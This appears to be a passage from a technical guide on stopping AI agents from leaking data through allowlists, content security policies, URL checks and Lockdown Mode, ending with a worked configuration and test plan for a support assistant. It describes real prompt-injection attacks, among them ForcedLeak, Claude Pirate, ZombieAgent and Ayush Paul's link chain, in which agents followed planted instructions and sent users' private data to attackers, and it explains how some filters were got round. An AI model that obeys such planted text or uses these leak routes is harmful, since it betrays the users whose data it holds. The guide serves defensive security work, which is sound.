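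### ForcedLeak and the $5 domain

Salesforce Agentforce is a platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. A related feature, Web-to-Lead, lets the company put a form on its public website and saves each submission as a record of a possible customer, called a lead. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent to process the new lead, it also followed those instructions, looking up other leads' details and putting them into an image address.

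Salesforce Agentforce had a content security policy that limited the hosts from which its page could load images. Willison's *ForcedLeak* notes that the policy still had a wildcard entry for a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone who bought the domain would receive whatever data the image requests carried. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the domain was for sale for as little as $5. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* confirms the price and says that the researchers registered the domain.

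The flaw's CVSS score rose from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Nudge Security's timeline shows that Noma reported it on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On September 8, Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list, which blocks agents from sending output to unlisted addresses. Noma published its findings on September 25. The Hacker News does not mention any actual theft, but it recommends searching existing leads for suspicious instructions.

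Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Security's research group, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak. Both attacks begin with planted instructions and an image that loads automatically, but they need different fixes. Salesforce's allowlist contained no relay, and every service on it may have been harmless when someone added it.

Taking back the domain fixed this particular leak. Trusted URLs gives broader protection, but it is another allowlist, and its entries can also expire. The lasting repair is ownership monitoring:

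- For each entry, the operator records who owns the domain, why the system needs it and when the registration expires.
- A program checks the public registration records every day. It warns the operator several weeks before a domain expires and suspends the entry if the domain's creation date changes, which usually means that the old registration lapsed and somebody registered the name again.
- Entries expire after a fixed period unless someone confirms that the system still uses them.

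A company's own domains need these checks too. The people who let an old marketing domain expire may not know that a security policy still lists it. The company can renew its own domain or delete the entry, but if a supplier's domain is about to lapse, deleting the entry may be the only option.

Control of a subdomain can change without any change to the main domain's registration. If a company cancels a cloud service but leaves a subdomain pointing to it, another customer of the cloud provider may be able to claim the abandoned name. A wildcard entry in the allowlist permits all such forgotten subdomains, while a list of exact hosts leaves only a few to check.

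### Strangers' accounts on shared services

An attacker who can open an account on a permitted domain can use that account to receive leaked data, without buying a domain. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes several popular allowlist entries with this problem.

Companies that use Google's office software often permit `docs.google.com` so an agent can read their documents. The same host serves Google Forms, and whoever creates a form receives the answers. PromptArmor warns that planted instructions can make the agent submit private data to an attacker's form. The submission can be a GET request, so limiting the agent to GET does not prevent the leak. A path rule that permits only document addresses would block the form, but the operator needs a decrypting proxy to enforce it. Without one, it is safer to leave the host off the allowlist and have a loader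 copy the necessary documents through a company account.

Coding agents usually need access to a package registry, a public collection of installable software. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Planted instructions can therefore make an agent publish private files in a package that the attacker can download. Installing packages requires only downloads, so a method rule that blocks uploads works well. A company can also replace the public registry on its allowlist with an internal mirror that holds copies of approved packages and accepts no uploads from agents.

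GitHub has a similar weakness, since an agent can upload data to a public repository. An attacker can also use GitHub to publish further instructions for an agent that is already following planted ones. Restricting HTTP methods is harder here because Git, the program that copies projects to and from GitHub, uses POST for some downloads as well as for uploads, so copying a project usually fails if the proxy permits only GET. The proxy has to distinguish downloads from uploads by path and permit only the projects that the agent needs. A loader that reads single files can avoid this complication because it needs only GET requests.

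The broadest risk comes from wildcard entries for cloud providers. Suppose a developer wants an agent to read one storage folder on Amazon's cloud and permits `*.amazonaws.com`. Any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create storage under that domain and read whatever the agent sends to it. Microsoft's Azure has the same problem, because a customer can rent a virtual machine with a name under `cloudapp.azure.com` and log every request it receives. AWS's example firewall list and the list in the *Permission Denied* experiment both include the Amazon wildcard.

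PromptArmor recommends listing the exact host, which works if the host name includes the customer's name. But Amazon's storage service also accepts addresses with a shared host and the storage folder's name in the path. Listing the shared host would permit every customer's storage, so the operator should list the host that includes the customer's name and refuse the shared one.

### Files that left through Anthropic's own API

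Allowlisting exact hosts does not prevent leaks when the operator and the attacker use the same host under different accounts. Two reports on Anthropic's products describe this problem.

In September 2025, Claude could run code in a sandbox with limited network access. The default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of domains that also included `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models. Anthropic's API can also store files, and each file goes to the account whose API key is in the request, regardless of who is using Claude.

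Johann Rehberger realized that an attacker could supply their own key. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he describes a user asking Claude to summarize a document that contains planted instructions. Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file, then ran code that used the attacker's key to upload the file to the attacker's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could make several. Claude refused some versions of the instructions because they looked suspicious, but Rehberger found one that worked.

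Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety. On October 30, the company acknowledged that this had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic had not made that change when it released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same weakness in Cowork. In the main demonstration, which used the smaller model Claude Haiku, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of real estate documents and uploaded a Word file containing hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate with parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval.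 In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, also uploaded customer records.

Neither report includes a CVSS score or mentions a theft outside the researchers' own demonstrations. In both products, the network filter enforced its allowlist as written.

### Binding requests to one account

*How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic, by allowing its own API, had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function the domain offers.

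Anthropic fixed the flaw by putting a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. The proxy passes on only API requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key even if the key is valid. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, so attackers cannot use the API as a relay.

Anthropic's API servers could not have made this check, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other program. Only software inside the virtual machine can identify a request as coming from that machine and therefore needing to carry its token.

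Anthropic says its custom proxy failed while the well-established isolation software around it held, and concludes that the software a company builds itself is often the weakest. But the mistake was in the rule, so an older, better-tested proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the files through.

Placeholder credentials, like those in Claude Code's experimental proxy setting, would not have stopped this leak. They protect the user's own key, but an agent can still use a key the attacker has supplied, so the proxy also has to reject or remove every credential it did not issue.

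Operators can apply the same principle to other shared services. For example, Microsoft and Google let a company's decrypting proxy add a header that limits logins to the company's own accounts. This prevents an agent from logging in to an attacker's account, but it may not stop requests that need no login, such as an anonymous form submission.

### A script from YouTube

A CSP can also list the hosts from which a page may load scripts. If a permitted host returns a script written by someone else, that script runs with all the page's privileges.

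Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes how researchers at Parameter Labs used this to take over ChatGPT accounts. They created a conversation with a graph and a small web page, then published it with ChatGPT's ordinary sharing feature. ChatGPT displays such web pages in a preview frame, which the browser isolates from the rest of the site. The attack crossed that boundary as follows:

1. The graph loaded MathLive, a library for displaying mathematics, into the main ChatGPT page. MathLive accepted messages from other frames without checking who had sent them.
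2. The preview sent MathLive a message containing markup for an on-screen keyboard, and MathLive inserted that markup into the main page.
3. The markup created a new frame without the preview's isolation, so the browser treated the frame as part of ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT's CSP blocked scripts written directly into the frame but permitted scripts from YouTube. One YouTube service copied part of the requested address into its response, and the browser ran that response as a script.

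The script could read the victim's private conversations and act on the victim's behalf. The victim had to open the shared link while logged in and, in one of the two versions, also click the preview button.

InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that Parameter Labs told OpenAI about the flaw on October 18, 2026, and that OpenAI raised its severity to critical three days later. OpenAI classified the flaw as P1 and fixed it on October 26. The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts. They received a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered this a bit low for such a serious flaw.

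YouTube's service rejected the invalid request, but its error message included the text the researchers had supplied. An operator reviewing the allowlist would probably have thought of YouTube as a source of videos and had no reason to examine its error messages. Large sites have many such services, so checking them all is impractical.

A better fix is to identify trusted scripts by a random value, called a nonce, instead of by host. The server can generate a nonce for each page and put it in both the CSP and the developers' script tags. The browser runs only scripts with the correct nonce. An attacker who inserts a script tag does not know the nonce, so the browser blocks the script wherever it comes from. The developers must also remove the old host entries, because a policy with both will normally accept a script that matches either.

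A page that only needs to show videos can allow frames from YouTube instead of scripts. YouTube's code then runs in YouTube's own origin and cannot read the page around it. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing no scripts at all where a model's output appears. A chat application needs its own scripts, so this restriction is practical mainly if the application displays the answer in a separate frame.

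Check Point found another flaw in ChatGPT's previews, which OpenAI fixed on September 18. A CSP on scripts and images would not have stopped it. ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the frame's permissions still allowed them. A preview could use a second frame inside the first to open a window without the preview's restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that this got around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI had introduced in June to limit data theft. The fix for such a flaw is to deny the frame itself permission to open windows, which blocks the attempt whichever function the preview calls.

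### Questions to ask before listing a domain

Before adding a domain, an operator should ask four questions about it.

| Question | What to look for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Can strangers receive data there? | Forms, public uploads, and host names that any customer can rent | Exact hosts, with path rules if customers share a host |
| Does it forward requests? | Features that accept a web address, such as previews, translation and image search | Removal of the relay, or a path rule that excludes it |
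| Does it accept writes under any account? | Uploads that work with any valid key | Credentials bound to the operator's account, or a rule that permits only downloads |
| Who will own it next year? | The expiry date, and the person responsible for renewal | Ownership monitoring, and expiry dates for entries |

PromptArmor's similar set of questions covers whether strangers can open accounts on a domain, whether the domain accepts writes made with an attacker's key, and whether an untrusted party controls it now. The questions don't cover whether the domain forwards requests elsewhere or who might own it later, so the Teams service in EchoLeak and the Salesforce domain before it expired could both have passed.

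A stranger can sometimes learn something through a permitted domain without receiving a message. For example, a request can change a public download count on Hugging Face, which the stranger can then read. An operator should therefore look for any public counter, log or search result that a request can change. Such channels are slow, but a password is short enough to leak through them.

In a browser's allowlist, a separate rule for each type of resource is better than one list for all of them, because the risk also depends on what the page does with the response. A host that is safe as a source of images may be unsafe as a source of scripts.

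The answers also depend on which program will use the allowlist entry. If a fetch tool that handles private data needs pages from GitHub but the operator cannot enforce path and method rules, the loader can copy those pages in advance so that GitHub can be left off the fetch tool's allowlist.

A domain that passes today may fail after its owner changes the service. For instance, a document service may add link previews, or a supplier may move its downloads to a shared cloud host. The operator should ask the questions again at each renewal of an entry, and sooner if the service announces a feature that accepts uploads or web addresses.

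## What can protect a system that must read the open web?

A search assistant has to open sites that nobody could list in advance, so a short domain allowlist would block pages it needs. Its operator can instead check whole web addresses, have the assistant read stored copies of pages, or ask the user to approve unusual requests.

### OpenAI's case against trusted-site lists

In January 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of well-known sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which defeats software that checks only the first domain. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless pages, and users learn to dismiss the warnings without thinking.

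Repeating the check at every redirect answers the first objection. The second is harder because it comes from the size of the web, and better code won't help. A company assistant that reads six suppliers' sites will rarely have this problem, but a public assistant will have it constantly.

### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address. If an address already exists on the public web, independently of any conversation, it probably doesn't contain this user's private data. The check works as follows:

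1. A crawler explores public pages, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open a page or load an image automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking anyone.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning with the address.

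In the example of the employee and the supplier, planted instructions told the model to write an address with the contract price in the query. The crawler has never encountered that address, so the agent cannot load it automatically, even if the host is reputable. This is an advantage over a domain allowlist, which permits any query to a listed host. The image address in *EchoLeak* pointed to a permitted Microsoft service, but it contained confidential details, so an index of public addresses would probably not have included it.

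OpenAI describes the design in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Johann Rehberger, who reported the ChatGPT image leak in 2023, summarizes it on Embrace The Red. OpenAI uses its own index, though Rehberger had once guessed that ChatGPT consulted Bing's. As he understands it, an address the user types also counts as safe for the rest of that chat.

OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. According to the company's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Safe Url covers page visits in the Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that writes long reports from many sources. OpenAI says most attempts to steal data fail earlier because the model refuses to cooperate. Safe Url is meant for the attempts that the model doesn't refuse, such as a 2025 attack that used an email worded like a routine message about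 personnel matters and worked in half of the company's tests.

Rehberger considers the design a significant improvement but doubts that every OpenAI developer will know about it and use it. The company's earlier image check was missing from two of its apps.

An untrustworthy author can get a page into the index, because anyone can publish one and wait for the crawler to find it. OpenAI says that an indexed page may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions. The check also blocks some harmless requests, such as one for a news story that the crawler has not reached yet.

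### Fetching only addresses from the conversation

Anthropic's web fetch tool can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user message, a result from one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier web search or fetch result. This check needs no index. Claude cannot open an address it has composed itself.

When Anthropic released the tool, Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, called the ban on addresses the model composes the most protective part of the rule, because attackers often tell the model to put private data into a new address. He objected to trusting everything in user messages, since many applications paste untrusted text into them. RAG applications often do this with retrieved passages, so the tool treats any attacker's addresses in those passages as if the user had supplied them.

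The tool permits addresses that appear in other tools' results, which creates another gap. If the model puts an address in a command that prints its input, the printed copy becomes a permitted address. Anthropic describes this problem in the November 2026 edition of its guide and offers a setting, `url_sources`, that lets developers exclude chosen tools as sources of addresses. Developers can instead list only the tools they trust, which is safer because tools added later stay excluded.

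The November guide also says that the tool refuses any address that appears to contain a password or API key, unless that credential is in the system prompt or the text of a user message. This is a useful extra safeguard for credentials, but it doesn't cover other confidential information, such as a contract price.

Anthropic's rule handles new pages better than OpenAI's check, because the tool can open a page as soon as a search returns it. But OpenAI's check is harder to influence from within a conversation, because a planted passage cannot add an address to the crawler's index. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that its rule leaves some risk. It suggested using a domain allowlist, capping the number of fetches, or turning the tool off where data theft is a concern.

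### The hole that Ayush Paul found

In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (July 2026) wrote that the design had impressed him and described how Ayush Paul got around it. Claude's chat app stores memories of past conversations, so it can have private data to leak even if the user has uploaded nothing.

Paul built a website with planted instructions that told Claude to look up the user's profile by following links, one letter at a time. Each link led to a page with links for the next letter. The site displayed the instructions only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing suspicious. Paul's server log recorded the user's name, employer and home city. *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, reports that Paul had never told Claude the city and that Claude had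 inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon.

Claude chose which link to follow based on the private data, and Paul's site used each choice to generate the next set of links, so that by the last page the address contained the whole name. Anthropic's rule didn't prevent this because Anthropic had assumed that an address copied from a web page could not carry private data, since the model had not written it.

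Anthropic paid no reward, saying that it had already found the problem. It fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless a search or the user supplies the chapter's address.

Developers who use Anthropic's API may not have this protection, because the November guide still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default. To match the repair, they have to exclude `web_fetch` in the `url_sources` setting.

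The blog post suggests the less restrictive fix of letting the tool follow links only on domains that the user has named in the current conversation. This would have blocked Paul's attack unless the user had named his site. The tool could still read multi-page manuals, but this would require an extra confirmation.

### How much a choice of address can reveal

The repair removed the chain of generated links, but the model can still choose which existing addresses to request. An attacker who can read the logs of the servers at those addresses can get information from that choice. Rehberger described this channel in 2023, and he reports that OpenAI also acknowledges it in its paper.

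Suppose the attacker can watch N permitted addresses and the model makes k fetches in order. There are N possibilities for each fetch, so there are Nᵏ possible sequences. One bit distinguishes between two possibilities, so the most that a sequence can convey is:

log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N bits

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, one fetch conveys 5.17 bits and five convey 25.8. Rehberger points out that a large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could assign meanings to thousands.

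| Addresses the attacker can watch | 1 fetch | 5 fetches | 30 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (Paul's links on each page) | 4.8 bits | 23.8 bits | 142.6 bits |
| 36 | 5.2 bits | 25.8 bits | 155.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 49.8 bits | 299.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 66.4 bits | 398.6 bits |

These are upper limits, and a model that makes spelling mistakes will convey less. For comparison, a six-digit login code contains 19.9 bits and a strong random key 128. *The Read-Only Lie* estimates that Paul's attack took about 30 fetches and so conveyed about 143 bits.

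Limiting the number of requests protects long secrets much better than short ones. To extract a 128-bit key in five fetches, an attacker would need a set of about 51 million addresses to choose from. If a contract price is a whole number of euros below 10,000, one fetch from a set of 10,000 addresses reveals it. Such a set is more practical against a public index than against Anthropic's rule, which requires every address to appear in the conversation.

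A cap also has to cover a long enough period. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting has no default value, and its count resets with each turn of the conversation. Failed fetches count toward it, and they should, because a server can log a request for a page that doesn't exist.

**No-repeat rules** achieve little. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. With 36 addresses and five fetches, this leaves 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 = 45,239,040 possible sequences, which can carry 25.4 bits instead of 25.8. Over 30 fetches, the limit falls from 155.1 bits to 128.6, which is still enough for a strong key. The rule does break the simplest code, in which each address stands for a letter, because a word with a double letter needs the same address twice.

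**Caching** has much the same effect if the cache fills when the model first requests a page. A second request for the same address stays inside the system, but the first still reaches the attacker. Anthropic's fetch tool has such a cache to save time, and developers can bypass it.

Requests that arrive out of order are a bigger obstacle for the attacker. If five different addresses from the set of 36 reach the server in an unknown order, they can carry only 18.5 bits, because there are 376,992 possible combinations. But an attacker can avoid this by preparing more addresses.

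### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware had already used this method against ChatGPT. In earlier attacks, planted instructions told ChatGPT to add private data to an attacker's web address, so OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from modifying addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the researcher Zvika Babo got around that rule with an email that listed a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and opened the addresses that spelled out the private data, without changing any of them.

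To keep the characters in order, Babo prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the message. A ten-character message needs 360 addresses, one for each letter and digit at each position. The attacker can reconstruct the message whatever order the requests arrive in, and since no address occurs twice, neither a no-repeat rule nor a cache reduces how much data leaks. *The Read-Only Lie* proposes detecting such attacks by looking for a series of requests in which the path grows by one character each time. That would have caught Paul's version but not Babo's, because Babo's addresses don't get longer.

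Radware also found a way to make the theft continue across chats. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory feature in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could use memory first and then the service. A file that the user shared could plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email before every reply. A cap on each conversation gives little protection against this, because the cap resets with every new chat.

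As Radware (2026) points out, the requests came from OpenAI's servers, out of sight of a customer's own web gateway or firewall.

Babo reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user has supplied it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. Attacks therefore take longer to prepare, because the crawler must first find the attacker's pages. An attacker can still extract data through the choice of which indexed pages ChatGPT opens.

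### Lockdown Mode

Even one permitted address can leak one bit of information, because the model can either fetch it or not. An attacker could plant an instruction telling the model to fetch the address only if a contract has a penalty clause. To close the channel completely, the system must prevent any request from reaching the attacker's server.

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits web browsing to cached pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing then sends no live requests outside OpenAI's own network. The attacker therefore has no log to read, regardless of the number of addresses and fetches.

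This protection depends on how the cache fills. If a request for a page missing from the cache caused a crawler to fetch it, the site's owner would learn of the request. The system should instead return an error, and its crawler should choose what to visit without regard to any user's conversation.

OpenAI introduced the setting in February 2026 for organizations and recommended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams. In June it began offering the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, as Willison (2026) noted. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what users give up:

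- Search results may be out of date, incomplete or unavailable.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and cannot retrieve them from the web.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, do not work.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network.

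Connected apps are the main exception. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and blocks actions that change data in an app, when these conflict with its protections. It doesn't turn off all apps in company workspaces, where administrators decide which ones remain available. OpenAI advises companies against enabling apps they don't trust, or actions whose results an attacker might be able to see. Posting a comment to a public project is one such action. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it can give the system private data that an attacker could then steal through planted instructions.

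Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, and it leaves ChatGPT's memory on. It also does not stop planted instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file from reaching the model and making an answer wrong. OpenAI warns that data may leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The flaw Check Point found in ChatGPT's previews allowed a leak of this sort, because it did not use the web browsing feature.

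### When to ask the user

If ChatGPT cannot verify a link, the user may see a warning that the link could contain information from the conversation. Safe Url can also show the user what information the request would send. This is more helpful than showing only the address, because few people can recognize their own data in a long query.

Asking the user for approval works best when it is done rarely and the private data is plainly visible. A user who sees their home address in a link to an unknown site has good reason to refuse. If the model has encoded the data, the user sees what looks like a random string, which many harmless links also contain. In ZombieAgent, each request disclosed only one character, so a user would have had to notice the pattern across a series of requests. Safe Url lets indexed addresses through without warning the user.

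OpenAI's other response to an unverified link is to tell the agent to find another way, without interrupting the user. This suits most research questions, where a second source will do. Asking for approval is better when only the user can tell that a page is necessary, such as a private link from a colleague. A loader that runs overnight has no user to ask, so it should refuse unverified addresses and record them for an administrator.

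Personal users can turn off Lockdown Mode for one chat. This is a broad form of approval, because it restores live access for every later request in that chat, including requests caused by planted instructions. Someone who needs one live page is safer opening it in an ordinary browser, checking the relevant passage, and pasting it into the chat.

### Four choices compared

| Choice | Leak it prevents | Leak that remains | Freshness | Burden on the user |
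|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list | Any request to an unlisted host | Data sent to a listed host that an attacker can use | Live pages, but only from listed sites | Low for a fixed set of sites, high for open research |
| Known address | Private data written into a new address | The choice among known addresses | Live pages, though an index may lack new ones | Low, with occasional warnings |
| Cached copy | Any message to a website through browsing | Apps and other features that still use the network | As old as the copy | No prompts, but missing pages and features |
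| User approval | Requests that the user recognizes as suspicious | Encoded data, small pieces and requests approved out of habit | Live pages | High if prompts are frequent |

The known-address rule is the best default for an assistant that needs live pages from anywhere on the web, because it blocks the fastest way to steal data and seldom interrupts the user. It isn't enough when leaking even a few bits would do serious harm, as with a login code or the answer to a yes-or-no question about a merger. For those conversations, cached copies are the better choice, even though they may be out of date.

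The software can also switch from live pages to cached copies once a confidential passage enters the prompt. This restricts the system less than removing the public fetch tool. The software should treat stored memories as confidential too. Otherwise, a new chat will start with live access while the user's name, employer and city are already in the prompt.

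## How would one deployment be configured and tested?

An assistant that needs only a few sites can use a short domain allowlist. Suppose a company that sells heating equipment wants such an assistant for its support staff. The assistant should answer from the company's manuals and the websites of two suppliers, one of valves and one of pumps. It also needs customer records, for example to check whether a boiler is under warranty. Staff read the answers in a browser. The company, its hosts and its traffic figures are invented.

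Four components contact the network. A loader copies the manuals and supplier pages into the corpus every night. A fetch tool opens the live version of a page when an employee needs the latest information, such as a recall notice. A tool server looks up customer records, and the browser displays the answers. The loader, fetch tool and tool server run on isolated networks whose only exit is an outbound proxy, which has a separate allowlist for each. The model cannot run code, so it cannot change the checks inside these components.

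Customer records stay out of the corpus. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that similarity search often covers a whole index before the application checks who may see what, so result counts or timing can reveal other people's documents. In this design, the model gives the tool server a customer number, and the server confirms that the employee may see that record before it builds the address. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a browser agent in production, also favors specialized tools with limits set in code.

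### Building the list from observed traffic

*Egress Control for AI Agents*, a guide for practitioners, recommends first running the agent on real tasks with the proxy in log-only mode, which records every destination but blocks none. The operator then turns the log into a policy and starts enforcing it. According to the guide, an allowlist based on guesses is usually too permissive and still omits hosts the agent needs.

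Log-only mode also lets a theft succeed, which the guide doesn't mention. The company therefore tests with 200 old support tickets whose personal details have been replaced, a test database of invented customers, and credentials that work only on that database. A firewall still blocks access to all other internal machines, because a forged request could damage them even without stealing data.

| Host in the log | Component | Requests | Decision |
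|---|---|---|---|
| `manuals.heating.example` | Loader, fetch tool | 1,412 | Permit |
| `docs.valves.example` | Loader, fetch tool | 866 | Permit |
| `www.pumps.example` | Loader, fetch tool | 538 | Permit |
| `files.pumps.example` | Loader | 97 | Permit, because the supplier keeps its PDF manuals there |
| `crm.heating.example` | Tool server | 204 | Permit |
| `ads.vendor.example` | Loader | 190 | Refuse, because the corpus doesn't need advertisements |
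| `stats.toolkit.example` | Tool server | 61 | Refuse, and turn off usage reporting in the library responsible |
| `visitor.example` | Fetch tool | 1 | Refuse, and find the page that led the model there |

The log shows that the pump supplier keeps its PDFs on a second host, which few people would have guessed. It also contains three hosts that the assistant doesn't need, so the company shouldn't copy every observed host into the allowlist. Before permitting a host, the company checks who can write there, receive data there or take over the domain.

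A short trial can miss hosts that are rarely needed. If a fraction p of conversations requires a particular host, the chance that none of n independent test conversations requires it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a host that one conversation in 100 requires, that chance is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, after 200 conversations, and it falls below 5% after about 300. The company should therefore add test tickets for rare but important tasks, such as a safety recall.

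### The policy

All entries are exact host names and allow only `https` on port 443.

| Component | Permitted hosts | Methods | Content types | Size and request limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | `manuals.heating.example`, `docs.valves.example`, `www.pumps.example`, `files.pumps.example` | GET | HTML, PDF, PNG, JPEG | 20 MB per file, 5,000 requests a night |
| Fetch tool | `manuals.heating.example`, `docs.valves.example`, `www.pumps.example` | GET | HTML | 2 MB per page, 3 requests per conversation |
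| Tool server | `crm.heating.example`, only at 10.20.0.15 | GET | JSON | 100 KB per record, 5 records per conversation |
| Browser | `help.heating.example` | GET, and POST for questions | The site's own pages, styles and scripts, plus PNG and JPEG | 1 MB per image, 60 questions an hour |

The proxy restricts which hosts the first three components can reach, and the components' own code enforces the limits in the other columns. The application that calls the model also has to contact the model provider's API. None of the four components can reach that host, so planted instructions cannot use them to upload files to an attacker's account there.

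The fetch tool opens only addresses that the loader has already recorded. Once the tool server returns a customer record, the fetch tool stops working for the rest of the conversation and the assistant answers from stored copies. The address restriction is still necessary because an employee may paste a customer's details into a question without looking up the record, which leaves the fetch tool working.

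The help site sends this Content Security Policy (CSP) with each page:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; style-src 'self'; img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'; form-action 'self'; base-uri 'none'`

The `default-src` rule in the content security policy (CSP) blocks every type of resource that has no rule of its own. Forms need a separate rule because `default-src` doesn't cover them. A CSP cannot limit the method, size or number of requests, so the help site's server has to do that. The application also removes links to other hosts from the answers.

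The loader copies diagrams to the help site, so the browser never has to load an image from a supplier. Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* describes an alternative, an image proxy that strips query strings, blocks redirects and fetches only from listed domains. That would suit a company that needs live images, but private data can still travel in the URL path, which copying the diagrams in advance avoids.

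### Five requests

The first two requests are legitimate and the other three are hostile.

1. **A new manual.** At night, the loader requests `https://files.pumps.example/p40/manual.pdf`. The host is on the loader's list and leads to a public address. The server labels the file as a PDF, and its first bytes agree. The host list and the type check admit it.
2. **A warranty question.** An employee asks about customer 48213. The tool server confirms that the employee may see the record, then requests it from `crm.heating.example`. The proxy would normally refuse a private address, but the tool server's entry permits this host at this one address. The fetch tool then turns off.
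3. **A search that contains a phone number.** In another conversation, an employee pastes a customer's phone number into a question. A comment on the valve supplier's site contains planted instructions, and the model tries to put the number into a search on that site, which shows recent searches to all visitors. The host is on the list, so the proxy would permit the request. The fetch tool refuses it because the loader never recorded that address.
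4. **A redirect to the customer database.** An attacker has broken into the pump supplier's site and made a recorded page redirect to `https://10.20.0.15/`. The fetch tool checks the new address before following the redirect and refuses it because the host is not on its list.
5. **An image on an attacker's host.** Planted instructions lead the model to put a customer's address into the query of an image on `visitor.example`. The CSP permits images only from the help site, so the browser doesn't send the request.

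### Tests with a harmless marker

Before launch, the company tests each control with the value `marker7q4k`, which stands in for a secret. It contains only lowercase letters and digits, so it appears unchanged in a web address or domain name. The tester sets up a web server outside the company's network and a name server for the web server's domain, and keeps both off every allowlist.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
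|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Ignores the proxy settings and tries to send the marker from each component's environment to the test server | The connection fails |
| Redirect off the list | Makes a recorded page on the manuals site redirect to the test server, with the marker in the address | The fetch tool requests the page but refuses the redirect |
| Private address | Adds a test name to a temporary copy of the list and points it to an internal test machine | The proxy looks up the name but refuses to connect |
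| Mislabeled file | Puts a ZIP archive containing the marker on the manuals site and labels it `application/pdf` | The loader rejects the file, and the marker does not enter the corpus |
| Name lookup | Looks up a name that contains the marker, first directly and then through the proxy | The direct lookup fails, and the proxy refuses the name without looking it up |
| Image in an answer | Makes the application display a prepared answer with an image on the test server and the marker in its address | The browser reports a policy violation and loads no image |

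The marker should not appear in the logs of the test server, its name server or the internal test machine. An empty log could also mean the test equipment is broken, so the tester first sends the marker from an ordinary laptop and confirms it arrives. Each component should also make one permitted request successfully.

The private address test needs a temporary allowlist entry because the host check would otherwise refuse the name before the address check could run. The image test uses a prepared answer because a model might decline to write the image address. *The Framing Gap* found that a model that resists one wording may follow another, so a refusal is little evidence that the browser's policy works.

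Another test checks the rule that turns off the fetch tool. The tester puts the marker in an invented customer record, asks the assistant to read the record, and then asks for the live version of a recorded page. The fetch tool should reject the request. The company repeats all the tests after any change to the lists, the network or the software that reads addresses.

### Approving and removing exceptions

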